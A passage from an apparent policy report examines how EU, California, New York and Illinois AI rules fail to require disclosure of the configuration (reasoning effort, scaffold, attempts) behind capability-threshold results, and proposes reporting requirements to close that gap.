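A capability threshold is hard to apply unless it specifies the configuration to be tested. If a regulator had set the threshold at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been below it in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort and above it in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning. A rule about abilities "recorded" in the most advanced models has the same gap unless it also specifies how they are recorded. A usable rule would name the test version, require the strongest configuration that a relevant user could reach, and specify how to count refusals and repeated attempts. It would also have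 to deal with developers that have little incentive to elicit a high score.

Compute has a practical advantage over both additions because developers know the figure early. According to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must favour definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify.

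Training compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because companies seldom publish the figure. Inference compute does badly on all three because the customer chooses much of it after release. A test score comes too late for the first criterion but could do best on the third if outsiders can run the same configuration. The most defensible approach is to keep training compute as the early trigger, add a capability test just before release, and repeat the test when a new setting makes the old result doubtful.

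### What a filing reveals about the tested system

The laws ask for different documents, and hardly any of them identify the configuration behind a result.

| Rules | Must the developer disclose the tested configuration? | Must it match what customers get? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act | No fixed list of settings; testing documentation on request | No explicit rule, but risk assessment continues after release |
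| EU Code of Practice | Partly, in a report to the AI Office | Tests should match realistic misuse and expected use |
| California, New York, Illinois | No | No |

In its EU notification, a provider must estimate training compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. The notification includes benchmark results only if the provider contests the classification. In that case, the Commission strongly advises the provider to mention other facts that bear on the model's ability, including expected tool use and context length. The list does not include reasoning effort or the number of attempts, though "any other information" could cover them.

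The Commission can ask for technical documentation of the testing process and results. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. If the Commission runs its own test, it can choose the configuration.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to the practice recommended for dangerous-capability evaluations. Under its July 2025 safety and security chapter, companies that sign agree to elicit a model's abilities as well as realistic misusers could, and to test the model as it is expected to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. They also agree to update their report to the AI Office when a model's abilities change materially, and more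 inference compute is one of the examples given. That covers three of the five changes above that leave the weights unchanged.

The Code is voluntary, however, and a provider can use other adequate means. It also doesn't require the tested and deployed configurations to be identical, which is sensible because a capability test often needs the safeguards off. The public may see only a summary of the report, so outsiders might still not know which effort setting produced a result.

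The state transparency reports cover much less. Every frontier developer must list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and outside evaluators' role. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A system card can serve as the report, and a good one may describe the settings in detail, but these requirements don't include them.

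The developer of the previous section's hypothetical model, which crossed its threshold at maximum effort but not at medium, could report "below the threshold" without naming the effort setting. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that knew about the maximum-effort result would probably break that rule by reporting this. A developer that had never tested the model at maximum effort could argue that its statement was reasonable and in good faith. The prohibition therefore deters developers from hiding a bad result more than it encourages them to run tests that might reveal one.

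The registration documents don't show which system was tested either. New York's disclosure statement lists the developer, its offices, its owners and three contacts, but doesn't mention models or tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar statement. It also requires machine-readable risk summaries to make claims about models easier to verify, but software can compare only the settings that the summaries include.

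Illinois' annual audits, which start in 2028, could uncover more. The auditor can see unredacted materials and anything else reasonably necessary, and must describe its methods and the information it reviewed. But its job is to check whether the developer complied with the law, and it does not have to rerun any evaluations. If the developer's framework promises tests at the highest effort setting on sale, the auditor can check for them; otherwise, a single medium-effort run may pass.

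The frameworks therefore matter more than they appear to, because all three states require large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. In New York, a company that doesn't comply can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general could enforce a commitment to state the reasoning effort, limits, attempts, scaffold and safeguards for every risk result much more easily than a vague sentence about "appropriate elicitation".

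New York could also close the gap for everyone, since the office in charge of the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. If the office required developers to report those five settings and the exact model identifier, each result would be a few lines longer, and the office could see whether customers can select a stronger configuration than the one the developer tested.
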